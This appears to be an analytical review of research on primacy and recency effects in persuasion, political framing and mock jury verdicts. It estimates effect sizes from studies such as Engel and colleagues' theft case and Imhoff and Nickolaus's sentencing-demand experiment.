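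In *Now I Like It, Now I Don't*, Aldrovandi, Poirier, Kusev and colleagues (2011) questioned the assumption that online judgments are independent of memory. Participants rated each word in a list for pleasantness, and the researchers varied where a negative word appeared. Keeping participants busy for a while before the judgment task made them less likely to recall a negative word that had come last, so the last item can lose its advantage in recall well within a week. The trial experiments have not established that a short break before judgment reduces recency. This result makes that more plausible, although judging a list of words is very different from judging two legal cases.

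So memory probably plays some part in the effects of timing, but what a judge remembers would be a poor predictor of the verdict. If Haugtvedt and Wegener's (1994) amount-of-thinking account is right, the verdict after a week depends on how firm an opinion the judge formed, whether or not the judge can repeat the arguments behind it.

### Political messages days or weeks apart

Political scientists returned to the question of timing because campaigns rarely deliver both sides at once. A voter may see one side's advertisement in September and the other's in October. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported two experiments in which people received competing messages either together or some time apart. Many such messages are frames, which present an issue in terms of one consideration. One frame might present a tax on sugary drinks as a matter of public health,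 and an opposing frame as a matter of household costs.

Chong and Druckman found that competing messages cancelled each other out when people received them together. When days or weeks separated the messages, most people gave more weight to the latest one, because the effect of the earlier one had faded. This supports the forgetting model's prediction that a gap increases recency. That prediction failed in Wilson and Miller's experiment, but the two results may be compatible. Wilson and Miller's students already showed very strong recency without a gap, so a gap may have had little room to increase it, whereas Chong and Druckman's messages cancelled out without one.

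Another framing experiment, with 1,324 participants, also found that when news frames competed over time, the most recent one had the strongest effect on opinion. This recency effect was weaker among people who knew more about politics. Repeating the same frame did not reliably strengthen its effect, although it could if the two exposures were close together.

Chong and Druckman also found exceptions. People who processed the messages deliberately had more stable attitudes and gave more weight to what they had heard earlier. In a later over-time experiment, reported in *Counter-Framing Effects*, they found that people motivated to form strong opinions in response to the first frames tended, under some conditions, to defend those opinions against later ones. This resembles Haugtvedt and Wegener's account and suggests that primacy after a gap, when it occurs, comes from people who made up their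 minds early rather than from slower forgetting.

Druckman, Fein and Leeper (2012) summed up this research as showing that, all else constant, "recency effects prevail", which favors whoever dominates the end of a policy debate. They then objected that the experiments control what people see and tend to use issues that get little attention elsewhere. When they let participants choose what to read about health care policy over time, the earliest frame came to dominate and people rejected later ones. People who can search freely can look for material that supports their existing opinion, thereby repeating the first message to themselves.

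The objection matters a great deal for election campaigns, but less for trials and formal debates, where the judge mostly hears what the two sides choose to present. Experiments with controlled messages are the better guide to trials and debates, but they don't transfer perfectly. A frame may be a single paragraph, while a full case contains many arguments, some of which answer the other side. A short frame may also fade faster than a case heard in full.

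### The textbook claim about back-to-back cases

Some textbooks draw the wrong lesson from Miller and Campbell. OpenStax's *Attitudes and Persuasion* teaches that arguments that come first, "such as in a debate", are more influential if the messages are back to back, and cites their experiment for the claim about timing. Lumen Learning also teaches that the first of two back-to-back messages tends to be more persuasive. A reader would naturally conclude that the first speaker has the advantage in an ordinary debate that ends in an immediate vote.

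Miller and Campbell found almost no order effect (0.06) when people heard both cases back to back and judged at once. Primacy appeared only when people heard the cases back to back and then waited a week before judging. The textbook rule leaves out the delay, so it presents a result from one schedule in one study as a general claim about consecutive speeches.

Later results for back-to-back cases and immediate judgments do not support the claim either. Insko's result of −0.60 leans towards primacy, but Wilson and Miller found strong recency, Johnson found no order effect, and the 160 undergraduates who read the jury trial showed significant recency. If these five experiments show any tendency, it favours the side that speaks last.

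The mistake may persist because the proposed mechanism is plausible. *Primacy/Recency Effects* describes the 1959 hypothesis as saying that, without a delay between the messages, the first would interfere with how people process the second and so be more persuasive. But this interference should already have occurred by the time the second message ends, so it predicts primacy in an immediate judgment, which Miller and Campbell did not find. Smith does warn in the same entry that the findings "were not straightforward".

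LibreTexts reports the schedules correctly and uses them to advise speaking first if your opponent follows immediately and the decision comes later, and last if there is a gap between the cases and the decision comes right after the second. The advice to speak last has better support. All three tests with a week between the cases and a judgment right after the second found recency, and the experiments on political messages generally agree. The advice to speak first relies on Miller and Campbell's primacy result, which Insko, Wilson and Miller, and Johnson all failed to replicate. A speaker who expects the judge to wait a week has some reason to think that going last will help less than usual, but little reason to go first instead.

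## How far does the order of evidence shift mock verdicts?

In the mock jury study that gives the clearest estimate, about 30% of participants convicted when the incriminating evidence came first and about 56% when it came last, a recency effect of 26 percentage points. Several other experiments with legal evidence also found recency, but few allow a comparable calculation, and some moved a single piece of evidence instead of swapping the order of two cases.

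### A theft from an office safe

The estimate comes from two studies that used the same invented criminal case, reported in *Coherence-Based Reasoning and Order Effects in Legal Judgments* (Engel, Timme and Glöckner, 2020). An earlier version, *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (2017), contains the case materials and full statistical tables.

In the case, a building company accuses an employee, Hans H., of stealing €5,200 from its safe. Eight people, including Hans, have access to the safe, and its timer shows that someone last opened it at 19:14. At about 19:15, a technician saw someone hurry out of the accounts office. The technician later identified that person as Hans and claimed to be "at least 99%" certain. A car of the same type as Hans's, which is rare in the region, was also at the scene, and Hans had tried to break into a flat when he was 18. The defence relies mainly on a manager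 who saw Hans at 20:00 at a school event across town. The drive takes 45 to 50 minutes at that time of day, and Hans had also changed clothes.

Participants read the case on a screen, with a short argument from the prosecution or the defence after each partisan item. They could not go back to earlier items. The instructions were to convict only if the evidence convinced them beyond a reasonable doubt. At the end they gave a verdict and estimated, in percent, how likely it was that Hans had taken the money.

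Study 1 had 221 participants and compared two orders. In one, participants read five incriminating items, a neutral item, three exculpating items (favouring the defendant) and another neutral item. In the other, the two kinds of evidence roughly alternated. Study 2 had 332 participants and added an order with the exculpating evidence first. In both studies, about half of the participants also gave a provisional verdict midway.

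Unusually for research on order effects, the case has a benchmark for the right answer. In earlier work, Glöckner and Engel put the probability of guilt above 99.9% when the evidence is combined by Bayes' rule. Someone who reasoned perfectly from their figures would convict Hans regardless of the order in which the evidence was presented.

### Verdicts and estimates of guilt

In Study 1, participants convicted 32% of the time when the incriminating evidence came first and 40% of the time when the two kinds of evidence alternated, according to figures Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons* quotes from the published article. The difference was not significant (p = 0.21). Estimates of guilt were about 10 points lower when the incriminating evidence came first, a significant difference (p = 0.01).

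The verdict result is inconclusive by itself because, with about 110 people in each order, the 8-point gap has a margin of error of about ±13 points. Alternating the evidence is only halfway to reversing it, so we should expect about half the difference that a full reversal would produce. If the true gap was 8 points, a study of this size had only about a one in four chance of finding it significant.

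In Study 2, the published coefficients imply conviction rates of about 30% when the incriminating evidence came first, 43% when the evidence alternated and 56% when the incriminating evidence came last. The 26-point difference between the first and last of these orders has a margin of error of about ±13 points (p = 0.0002). It is about 1.1 on the log-odds scale, which corresponds to a Cohen's d of 0.6.

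Study 2 repeats the halfway comparison from Study 1. Moving the exculpating evidence from its alternating positions to the end lowered convictions by 8 points in Study 1 and by about 12 in Study 2. Together, the results suggest a drop of about 10 points (±9). This is reasonable evidence that the effect is real for this case, but both studies used the same story about a safe, so they can't show how much the effect varies from one case to another.

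Putting the exculpating evidence last made verdicts less accurate relative to the Bayesian benchmark. Order was far from the only problem, because even in the order most favourable to the prosecution, participants put the probability of guilt too low, at about 66% on average.

Based on these results, Engel and colleagues recommend giving the defendant the last word, as German law does, wherever the aim is to avoid false convictions. American federal procedure gives the last word to the prosecution. However, their experiment reordered evidence that participants were reading for the first time, whereas a closing speech comes after the jury has heard all the evidence, sometimes over several weeks. Engel and colleagues accept that this richer context might neutralise the effect, and they expect a lawyer's interpretation of the evidence to create a further order effect. The experiment did not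 test either possibility, so 26 points is not an estimate of the effect of giving the last closing speech.

### Why did verdicts move further than estimates?

In Study 2, reversing the order of the evidence raised estimates of guilt by about 13 points, from just under 54% to just over 66%, and raised the conviction rate by twice as much. Estimates of guilt rose 14.7 points among people who gave no provisional verdict and 10.8 points among those who gave one.

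This can happen because jurors convict only when their belief in guilt reaches a threshold. Suppose ten jurors each convict if they think guilt is at least 70% likely, and their estimates are 20, 40, 50, 58, 61, 64, 67, 72, 80 and 85. Three of them convict. If a change of order adds 13 points to every estimate, the four jurors between 58 and 67 cross the threshold and seven convict. The conviction rate rises by 40 percentage points, from 30% to 70%, although each estimate rises by only 13. If all ten estimates had been below 50, the same shift would have changed no verdicts.

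The effect on verdicts depends on how many people are just short of the threshold for convicting. The statistical tables allow a rough estimate of this threshold. In Study 2, participants who read the incriminating evidence first and gave no provisional verdict were equally likely to convict or acquit when they put the probability of guilt at 72%. Their chance of convicting was about 23% at an estimate of 62%, and about 76% at an estimate of 82%. In Study 1, the corresponding threshold was about 71%.

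Many participants must have been close to that threshold. The standard errors imply that estimates had a standard deviation of about 25 points. If the estimates followed a bell curve around 60%, about 1.5% of participants would fall within each one-point band near the threshold, so a 13-point shift would move nearly 20% of participants across it. The difference between this and the observed 26% is well within the margin of error.

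Order affected verdicts and estimates about equally. The shift in verdicts has a Cohen's d of about 0.6, and the shift in estimates has a d of about 0.5. Before conversion to d, the shift in verdicts looks larger mostly because this case was close.

Opinion was almost evenly divided, so the case was about as sensitive to order as a case can be. If the evidence had been strong enough for about 95% of participants to convict, an equally strong order effect would have moved the conviction rate only from about 92% to 97%.

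Participants appear to have given their verdict before their estimate, so someone who had just voted to convict may have chosen a high number to match. In that case, the verdict partly explains the estimate, rather than the reverse. Engel and colleagues fitted a model in which order changes the estimate and the estimate then changes the verdict, and found a significant indirect effect in both studies. But the model assumes this direction of influence. The arithmetic of thresholds holds either way, though the figure of about 70% may describe how people justify their verdicts as well as how they reach them.

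### A provisional verdict did not protect the first side

Halfway through the evidence, Engel and colleagues asked some participants which way they were leaning. The researchers expected this to favor the side heard first, since people who have stated a view might interpret later evidence to fit it. The table shows these participants' results in Study 2.

| Order of evidence | Leaned towards guilt halfway | Convicted at the end | Average final estimate of guilt |
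|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first | 61% | 33% | 53% |
| Alternating | 27% | 45% | 60% |
| Exculpating first | 12% | 58% | 64% |

After reading only the incriminating evidence, people were five times as likely to lean towards guilt as those who had read only the exculpating evidence, but they ended up much less likely to convict. The order difference in verdicts was +25 points among people who gave a provisional verdict and +27 among those who did not.

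These two figures are close, but the study could not measure the difference between them precisely. On estimates of guilt, the more sensitive measure, the provisional verdict reduced recency by 3.9 points, with a margin of about ±14. A provisional verdict may therefore have weakened recency considerably or strengthened it slightly, but it did not produce primacy.

The commitment was also weak, because participants were told that their answer was "of course not binding" and gave it anonymously on a screen. A juror who has argued for conviction in front of other people has more reason to defend that position. The Yale group's suspicion that early commitment causes primacy could therefore be right for public commitments even if it is wrong here.

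In the theft case, recency was just as large when no question came between the two halves. This also differs from Liekefett and Becker's experiments on homeopathy, where recency seemed to require a rating between the two texts. The kind of question may matter, since Liekefett and Becker asked how trustworthy the research was, while Engel and colleagues asked for a verdict. Qiao and Lagnado found recency only among participants who gave a judgment after every item.

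Engel and colleagues describe participants as correcting for the bias in the evidence they saw first, and find this reassuring for courts. That description seems too generous, because full correction would have given the groups similar verdicts. Instead, each group moved so far towards the side it saw second that it ended up favouring that side more than the other group did. This is overcorrection, or in other words a recency effect.

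Among people who read the evidence in the same order, those whose provisional verdict leaned towards guilt still ended with estimates about 24 points higher than those who had leaned towards acquittal. The first opinion may have influenced the last, but it is equally possible that some people were more inclined to convict throughout.

### Did people reinterpret the evidence?

Engel and colleagues asked whether "coherence-based reasoning" explains order effects. According to this theory, people who face conflicting evidence build one consistent account of what happened. As the account takes shape, supporting evidence starts to look stronger and opposing evidence weaker. The theory is consistent with order effects in either direction. An account based on the first items could distort how people see later ones, or people could pay more attention to the latest items and favor the account those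 items support.

To measure the distortion, the experimenters had participants rate the same kinds of evidence before and after the trial. Before the trial, the evidence appeared in everyday stories. In one story, a woman is "at least 99%" certain that she recognises the man who left flowers on a colleague's desk. Participants rated how likely this made it that he was the right man, from −5 to 5. After the trial, they rated the corresponding evidence against Hans on the same scale.

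Participants reinterpreted the evidence to fit the verdicts they had chosen. Their ratings shifted towards those verdicts by an average of 0.42 points in Study 1 and 0.57 in Study 2. These shifts were small, about 4% and 5% of the scale, but the standard errors were only 0.05, so they are very unlikely to be due to chance.

However, participants reinterpreted the evidence to about the same extent in every order, and Engel and colleagues found that this did not account for the order effect. The reinterpretation is a real bias that operates alongside recency. The studies do not establish what causes recency. The last items may simply have been freshest in participants' minds, since no one could look back at the earlier ones.

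### Other experiments that swapped the two sides

In a 1972 study of the order of presentation at trial, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and Virginia Andreoli varied which side's evidence came first and whether each side moved from its weakest evidence to its strongest or the reverse. According to the summary by Engel and colleagues, three of the four conditions showed significant recency.

Spottswood (2015), in *Ordering Proof*, reports average ratings from Thibaut and Walker's 1975 book, apparently for the same experiment. Participants rated the defendant's conduct from 1 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more clearly lawful. The average was 6.77 when the prosecution went first and the defence last, and 3.5 when the order was reversed. The gap of 3.3 points is more than a third of the scale. Cohen's d depends on the standard deviation, and if that was 2.5 points, for example, d would be about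 1.3.

The gap probably overstates what a side gains by going last. In the order that gave 6.77, the prosecution began with its strongest evidence and the defence ended with its strongest. In the reversed order, the defence seems to have begun with its strongest evidence and the prosecution to have ended with its strongest, so whichever side went last also had its best item just before the final rating. The difference between the two averages therefore mixes the effect of the order of the sides with the effect of the order of evidence within each side.

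The procedure may also have encouraged recency. According to Spottswood, the evidence was a list of isolated facts, read aloud with no story or summing-up, and participants rated the defendant's conduct throughout. A list like this is hard to remember, which favours the most recent facts when judgment follows immediately. Thibaut and Walker instead thought that people deciding a legal case deliberately hold back from a conclusion, and that this leaves them especially receptive to the second side. Both explanations predict the same result in this experiment, so we can't use it to decide between them.

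Pennington (1982), in *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, objected that research of this kind did not simulate courtroom procedure well enough. Pennington found a primacy effect in an experiment that kept more of a trial's structure.

We can also roughly estimate the recency effect among the 160 undergraduates who read trial excerpts in 1968. The researchers reported p < 0.05 for opinions and p < 0.01 for retention. With 80 people in each order, d must be at least about 0.31 to pass the 5% level and about 0.41 to pass the 1% level. If the researchers reported the strictest conventional level each result passed, d for opinions was between these values, which corresponds to a shift of about 14 to 18 percentage points in verdicts when opinion is evenly divided.

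The vaporizer trial used by Wilson and Miller produced a much larger effect, with a d of about 1.06 when students judged immediately. McKenzie and colleagues (2002) found a much smaller effect when they paired a strong prosecution case with a weak defence. Average confidence in guilt was 0.72 when the prosecution came first and 0.75 when it came last, a difference of 3 points on a 100-point scale. The weak defence may have had little influence in either position. With results this far apart, no single case should be taken to show the usual size of the effect.

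In 1959, Norman Anderson reported a recency effect among people who made successive judgments as prosecution and defence evidence arrived in different orders. Adrian Furnham's *The Robustness of the Recency Effect* (1986) replicated the finding with legal evidence. This is further evidence that recency is repeatable when people update their judgments as they go, but it does not show how large the effect is when they judge only once, at the end.

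More recent experiments have also found recency. Heather Price and Leora Dahl (2014) found it with alibi and eyewitness evidence, and Charman and colleagues (2016) found it with DNA and alibi evidence in an experiment where participants gave their judgment only at the end. For *Law and order effects* (2022), Maegherman and colleagues gave 407 law students a murder case followed by incriminating and exonerating evidence in various orders. They had predicted primacy, but ratings of the suspect's guilt showed recency. This result deserves some extra weight because any unconscious preference in the design or analysis would probably have favored primacy.

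### Moving one piece of evidence

Other experiments keep the order of the sides fixed and test whether a piece of evidence has more influence when it comes last. Costabile and Klein (2005) found more convictions when the incriminating testimony came last, and they tested whether memory explained the difference. If it did, people who heard the testimony last should have remembered it better, and people who remembered it better should have convicted more often. Spottswood reports that most, but not all, of the recency effect disappeared when Costabile and Klein controlled for memory statistically.

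This need not conflict with the weak link between memory and opinion in the 1960s experiments on whole cases. Forgetting one argument out of twenty matters less to a juror than forgetting the decisive piece of testimony, which is the main reason to convict. Costabile and Klein's analysis also has a limitation common to studies of this type, which is that people may remember testimony better because they find it damning. An effect of persuasion would then appear in the model as an effect of memory.

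*The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* (2021), published in *Applied Cognitive Psychology*, describes experiments that varied the strength of the last piece of evidence. In Studies 1a, 1b and 2, participants read about a homicide trial with four pieces of evidence, two strongly probative (highly informative about guilt) and two weakly probative. Participants convicted more often when the last piece was strong than when it was weak.

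The researchers also separated the strength of the evidence from its type by making the fingerprint evidence strong and the DNA evidence weak in Studies 1a and 1b, then reversing this in Study 2. Recency appeared in both versions, so it does not depend on whether DNA or fingerprint evidence comes last. Study 3 used a different trial and six pieces of evidence to make primacy more likely, but again only recency appeared.

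Enescu and Kuhn (2012) also found a recency effect when they varied the order of three witnesses in a filmed trial shown to Swiss criminal judges (*Serial effects of evidence on legal decision-making*).

Effects of single items could explain part of the advantage of speaking last, because only the second side can present its best evidence immediately before the verdict. The first side's disadvantage should depend on how much the judge hears after that side's strongest item, so a six-item trial can't show what would happen in a sixty-item trial.

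The final item is unlikely to explain the whole recency effect. In Study 1 of the theft case, the last item was neutral, and estimates of guilt were still lower when the exculpating evidence came late, so recency there must have come from a block of evidence near the end.

### The sizes side by side

In studies that swapped the sides completely and allow an estimate of d, d ranges from about 0.3 to just over 1. Effects of this size would move an evenly divided jury pool by about 14 to 45 percentage points. The theft case is near the middle of this range and has the best-documented numbers, so a d of 0.5 to 0.6 is reasonable for a close case in which people read the evidence once and judge it immediately.

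The average of the table's rows would be too high a figure for mock trials in general, because the table contains only experiments that found recency. Several others found primacy or no effect. Studies that reported their effect size in detail may also differ from those that did not.

A positive order difference means the prosecution (in the vaporizer trial, the plaintiff) did better when its evidence came last. The d values for the theft case are calculated from the published tables. A dash marks an unavailable figure.

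| What the researchers reordered | Study | Sample | Order difference | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Whole cases** | | | | |
| All evidence for each side, theft case | Engel and colleagues, Study 2 | 208 in the two opposite orders | +26 points in verdicts; +13 in estimates of guilt | 0.6; 0.5 |
| Incriminating evidence first v alternating | Engel and colleagues, Study 1 | 221 | +8 points in verdicts; +10 in estimates (about half of a full reversal) | 0.2; 0.4 |
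| Both sides of the vaporizer trial, judged at once | Wilson and Miller, 1968 | about 160 | equivalent to about +45 points in verdicts | 1.06 |
| Both sides of a jury trial | 1968 experiment with trial excerpts | 160 | equivalent to about +14 to +18 points in verdicts | about 0.3 to 0.4 |
| Both sides, and apparently the items within each | Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli, 1972 | — | +3.3 on a scale from 1 to 10 | — |
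| Strong prosecution and weak defence | McKenzie and colleagues, 2002 | — | +3 points in confidence in guilt | — |
| Incriminating and exonerating evidence, murder case | *Law and order effects* | 407 | recency in ratings of guilt | — |
| **Single items** | | | | |
| Incriminating testimony, first or last witness | Costabile and Klein, 2005 | — | more convictions when last | — |
| Strong or weak evidence in last place | *The effect of evidence order on jurors' verdicts* | — | more convictions when the last item was strong | — |

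## Why do other courtroom experiments find primacy or no effect?

The results disagree partly because some experimenters changed more than which side went first, or reordered witnesses or closing speeches instead of whole cases. These differences don't explain two clear primacy results, found by Stone in 1969 and Donald Pennington in 1982. No one appears to have repeated either experiment closely enough to show whether its result was right.

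*Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* (2025) lists one study that found primacy, eleven that found recency and one that found both. The list leaves out Stone and several experiments with mixed or null results. The paper's own experiments address a different question, whether deciding one case changes how people decide the next.

### Two primacy results

According to Engel and colleagues, one group of Stone's mock jurors read the prosecution's side of a criminal case, marked a tentative verdict, read the defence's side, marked another and then heard a forceful final speech from the prosecution. A second group read the defence's side first, with everything else the same. The side that came first had a clear advantage.

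The prosecution's final speech makes this result hard to interpret. If both groups heard it, the prosecution had the last word in either order, so the experiment could not measure what a side gains by speaking last. When the prosecution went first, the speech came straight after the defence's case and could undo some of its effect. When the prosecution went second, the speech followed its own case and may mostly have repeated it. That difference alone could make the prosecution do better when it went first.

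The tentative verdicts are a less convincing explanation. Stone's jurors committed themselves after hearing one side, which the Yale group would have expected to produce primacy. But the provisional verdict in the theft case was a similar commitment, and the recency effect remained.

Pennington tested Thibaut and Walker's claim that recency is pervasive in criminal trials. The mock trial had opening statements, witnesses, cross-examination and a judge's summing-up before the verdict. Pennington varied the order of the witnesses and of each witness's testimony. Participants convicted most often when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first and began with their strongest testimony.

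This result is about how to arrange evidence and does not show that the prosecution gains by going before the defence. It conflicts with the 2021 experiments on strong and weak final items, although those used only four or six pieces of evidence.

Spottswood thinks the summing-up may account for the difference. Of the seven studies Spottswood compared, Pennington's is the only one with a pause before the verdict and the only one with a simple primacy effect. Real trials also pause for legal instructions, so Spottswood expects the side that goes first to have the advantage in court. One experiment is weak support for that prediction, and by 2015 later researchers had not explored the effect of the summing-up in any depth. A summing-up is also more than a pause, because the judge takes jurors through the evidence again. When Wilson and Miller made students wait a week, recency faded to about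 zero but did not turn into primacy.

Two other studies are often cited as evidence for primacy. Pyszczynski and Wrightsman (1981) varied the length of each side's opening statement and found that mock jurors tended to follow the first strong presentation they read. This design changes how much each side says, so it cannot measure the effect of order. Wells, Wrightsman and colleagues (1985) found that the defence won more acquittals if it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. An early statement may help because jurors then hear the prosecution's witnesses with the defence's explanation already in mind.

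Another reason lawyers believe in primacy is the claim that 80% of jurors make up their minds after the opening statements. *Why Should the Prosecutor Get the Last Word?* (Mitchell, 2000) traces the figure to a 1985 article by Donald Vinson that cites no study anyone can check. An expert on juries had looked for the research and never found it.

### When a speech answers the other side

In Insko's 1962 experiment, mock jurors received a prosecution statement and a defence statement in either order. A one-sided statement gave only the evidence for its own side, while a two-sided one also dealt with the opponent's evidence. Engel and colleagues report recency when a one-sided statement came first and a two-sided one second. When the two-sided statement came first, jurors showed primacy if they knew from the start that the facts were in dispute.

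Mitchell gives a simpler account of an experiment with the same design, apparently Insko's. Order made no difference when both statements were one-sided or both were two-sided. When only one was two-sided, that statement had the advantage whether it came first or second.

On that description, Insko found an effect of content. Suppose the defence's statement is two-sided, the prosecution's is one-sided, and the defence wins 60% of jurors whether it speaks first or last. Swapping the order of the statements then makes no difference. But an experimenter who looks only at the groups where the defence spoke last will see the last speaker winning 60% of jurors, and may call that a recency effect.

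Mitchell points out that good lawyers always deal with the other side's evidence, so this experiment would imply little or no order effect in legal argument. Mitchell hesitates to draw that conclusion because the two-sided statements may have acknowledged the opposing evidence without attacking it. Engel and colleagues, however, describe the statements as dismissing that evidence.

### Jurors who enjoy thinking

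In *Juror Interpretations of Ambiguous Evidence*, Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) showed participants a 45-minute taped interrogation of a murder suspect who insisted on her innocence but told an imperfect story. Participants read one side's argument before the tape and the other side's afterwards. The researchers also measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking.

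According to Engel and colleagues, Kassin and colleagues found that people high in need for cognition were more influenced by the argument presented before the tape, and people low in it by the argument presented after. Haugtvedt and Wegener's amount-of-thinking account, which appeared four years after Kassin and colleagues' report, would predict this pattern.

This is probably the most informative of the older contrary results, because the two sides switched order while the evidence stayed the same. The tape was also deliberately ambiguous. A listener who hears the prosecution's theory first can take a hesitation as a sign of lying, but has less room to reinterpret the time on a safe's clock.

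Saad's partial follow-up did not find the same reversal. In the first of two experiments, Saad gave 224 people a case about a stabbing and varied the order and strength of the arguments. When rating culpability, people low in need for cognition were more prone to an order effect, while people high in it relied on the strength of the arguments. This fits Hovland's older view that thinking reduces order effects, and it is some evidence against the idea that thoughtful jurors favour whoever speaks first.

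### Sentencing demands in either order

The best evidence for no order effect is a preregistered experiment in *Combined Anchoring* (Imhoff and Nickolaus, 2021). Anchoring is people's tendency to shift their estimates towards a number they have just heard. In a German criminal trial, the prosecution asks for a sentence and the defence then usually asks for a shorter one. Some researchers had suspected that the prosecution gains by naming its figure first, and an unpublished manuscript had reported longer sentences when it did.

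The final sample was 475 advanced law students at several universities. They read about a man who made a surprise visit to his partner, saw her kissing another man in a bar and killed him with a blow from a glass bottle. The file included police and medical reports, witness statements, the defendant's criminal record and the relevant law. It presented manslaughter as agreed, so the students only had to choose a prison sentence.

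Imhoff and Nickolaus printed the two closing speeches on the front and back of one sheet and reversed the order for half the students. They also varied the demands. All figures in the table are in months, and a positive difference would mean the prosecution gained by going last.

| Prosecution's demand | Defence's demand | Average sentence, prosecution last | Average sentence, prosecution first | Order difference |
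|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 75 | 87.9 | 89.5 | −1.5 |
| 153 | 75 | 102.6 | 102.9 | −0.2 |
| 153 | 27 | 85.8 | 84.7 | +1.1 |

Raising the prosecution's demand by 48 months added about 14 months to the sentence, and lowering the defence's by 48 months took off about 17. Order had no effect on the average sentence, which was 92.2 months across all three pairs of demands whichever side went first.

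The researchers planned for enough students to detect a Cohen's d of 0.5 between any two of the six groups. Combining the groups by order gives a much more precise test. With about 235 students in each order and a standard deviation of about 25 months, the margin of error on the difference between orders is about ±4.6 months, or a d of ±0.18. That is equivalent to about 8 percentage points in verdicts when opinion is evenly divided. The experiment therefore rules out an order effect close to the d of 0.5 to 0.6 in the theft case, but it doesn't rule out an effect of 5 percentage points in verdicts.

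On average, each extra month that a side asked for moved the students' sentences by about a third of a month. Given the margin of error, this effect differed between the first and second demands by no more than about 0.06 of a month, if it differed at all.

However, the speeches presented numerical demands rather than whole cases, and every student had read the same evidence before reaching either speech. Students could turn the page back and compare the two figures, while participants in the theft case could not return to earlier items. Imhoff and Nickolaus accept that this may have weakened an order effect, but argue that it is realistic because German judges take notes and have both demands in front of them when they decide. A number is also much easier to write down than an argument. The result is good evidence about the order of closing speeches about the sentence, but much weaker evidence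 about the order in which people first learn the facts.

Students may also have differed in ways the average doesn't show. Depending on the order, the standard deviation of their sentences was 14 or 21 months when the demands were 30 months apart, and 28 or 31 months when the demands were 126 months apart. Imhoff and Nickolaus infer that some students moved towards the high demand and others towards the low one, rather than each averaging the two. Some may have followed the first speaker and others the last, in equal numbers. But the spread would look the same if students chose between the demands for reasons unrelated to order.

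### Does an early favourite bend later evidence?

Researchers who expect primacy usually attribute it to people forming an early favourite and then interpreting later evidence in its favour. Suppose each side has four items of evidence worth 10 points each, and a listener adds 2 points to any item that supports the current favourite and subtracts 2 from any item against it. The first side's opening item counts for 10 and its next three for 12 each, making 46. The second side's four items count for 8 each, making 32, so the first side wins by 14 points even though the evidence is equally strong on both sides.

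Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo looked for this bending in mock jurors. According to the American Psychological Association's *Jurors Distort Evidence to Favor Their Tentative Verdict* (2001), they gave 126 students a civil case and 122 a criminal one, then repeated the method with 148 prospective jurors at a Wisconsin courthouse. Participants first watched a 20-minute court video that warned them against hasty conclusions. As they read each witness's statement, they marked which party it favoured, which verdict they were leaning towards and how confident they were that it would win.

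About 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors distorted the evidence at least slightly in favour of the verdict they were leaning towards. Random variation in ratings would put about half of participants in that category. But the distortion increased with confidence and was about twice as large among prospective jurors as among students.

Asking people to name a favourite after every item may encourage them to defend it. This is unlikely to be the whole cause. In experiments by Dan Simon, which Spottswood describes, people distorted the evidence even when they did not know they would have to give a verdict.

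Bending helps whichever side is ahead *at the time*, which may not be the side that went first. A strong item can change the favourite, and bending then helps the new one. Other influences can also outweigh bending. In the example above, if fresher evidence counted for 50% more, the second side's 32 points would become 48 and it would win by 2. Spottswood lists Carlson and Russo's study, the best-known demonstration of bending, among those where recency dominated, so it did not produce the primacy effect that bending is supposed to explain.

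The theft case does not connect bending with primacy either. Participants bent the evidence towards their final verdict by about the same amount in every order. If those who convicted and those who acquitted also bent it equally, the conviction rates in Study 2 imply that the average rating moved 0.23 points towards innocence when the incriminating evidence came first, and 0.07 points towards guilt when it came last. Both shifts slightly favoured the side that came last, so although the bending may have been a consequence of the verdict, it was not pulling people back to the first side.

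*Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors’ Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (2012) provides better support for a link. In this experiment, some participants read the same favourable and unfavourable news stories before a trial, but in different orders. Later stories had more influence on which side they favoured while reading (recency), but earlier stories had more influence on how they bent the evidence and on their eventual verdicts (primacy). This pattern is puzzling if people simply bend evidence towards the side they currently favour, but it suggests that early information can influence the verdict in a way that does not show up in a running tally. The result does not carry over directly to two opposing cases within a trial, because the stories came before it.

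### Testing the explanations

Realism does not separate the primacy results from the recency results. Pennington found primacy with a fairly realistic trial, but Costabile and Klein, who also used witnesses with cross-examination, found recency, as did Enescu and Kuhn with a filmed trial. The effect of trial length is largely untested. Mitchell notes that in experiments on order effects, a "short" series has 2 to 12 items and a "long" one has more than 17, a number that even a simple trial can exceed.

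A reply from the second side could explain why the last speaker sometimes does better, and Insko's experiment supports this, but it cannot explain the primacy in Stone's and Pennington's experiments. A strong final item would also favour recency, so it could account for the size of the recency effect in some studies but not for a reversal to primacy.

Mitchell tried to predict whether criminal trials would show primacy or recency, using a list of variables that Rosnow and Robinson compiled in 1967. On that list, controversial, interesting and highly familiar topics favour primacy, while uninteresting and moderately unfamiliar ones favour recency. Jurors know a good deal about alibis and lying accomplices from television, but nothing about the case in front of them, so the list can support either prediction for the same trial. Mitchell concluded, "I simply do not know how to apply the concepts".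 If researchers cannot score a theory's conditions before a trial, the theory will be easy to fit to any result afterwards.

Small samples explain some of the conflict, but how much depends on the size of the true effect. If going last always gained a side 20 points, fewer than 1 in 10,000 experiments with 40 people per order would find significant primacy, so chance would be very unlikely to explain the primacy results of Stone and Pennington. If the average effect were small and varied between cases, both chance and real exceptions would be much more plausible explanations.

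Selective publication probably makes the published effects too large, but how it affects their direction is less clear. If order had no effect and journals printed every significant result, primacy and recency should appear about equally often. A record of eleven to one in favor of recency is therefore some evidence that recency is real, unless researchers or editors preferred that result. Their preferences may well have changed, since a primacy finding was welcome in Lund's day and a challenge to Thibaut and Walker was newsworthy in 1982. The unpublished manuscript on sentencing demands found primacy, so missing studies do not all show the same effect.

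### Why a count of studies cannot settle it

Counting significant results can hide an effect that is present in every study. Suppose 20 experimenters each test 40 people per order, and the true order difference is always +10 points. Each has about a 14% chance of finding significant recency, so about three will find it and 17 will report no significant effect. A reader who counts studies will conclude that order usually doesn't matter. Pooling the same data gives 800 people per order and a margin of error of about ±5 points, which is enough to find the effect. Adding more studies of the same size would narrow that margin, but still only about 14% of them would find significant recency.

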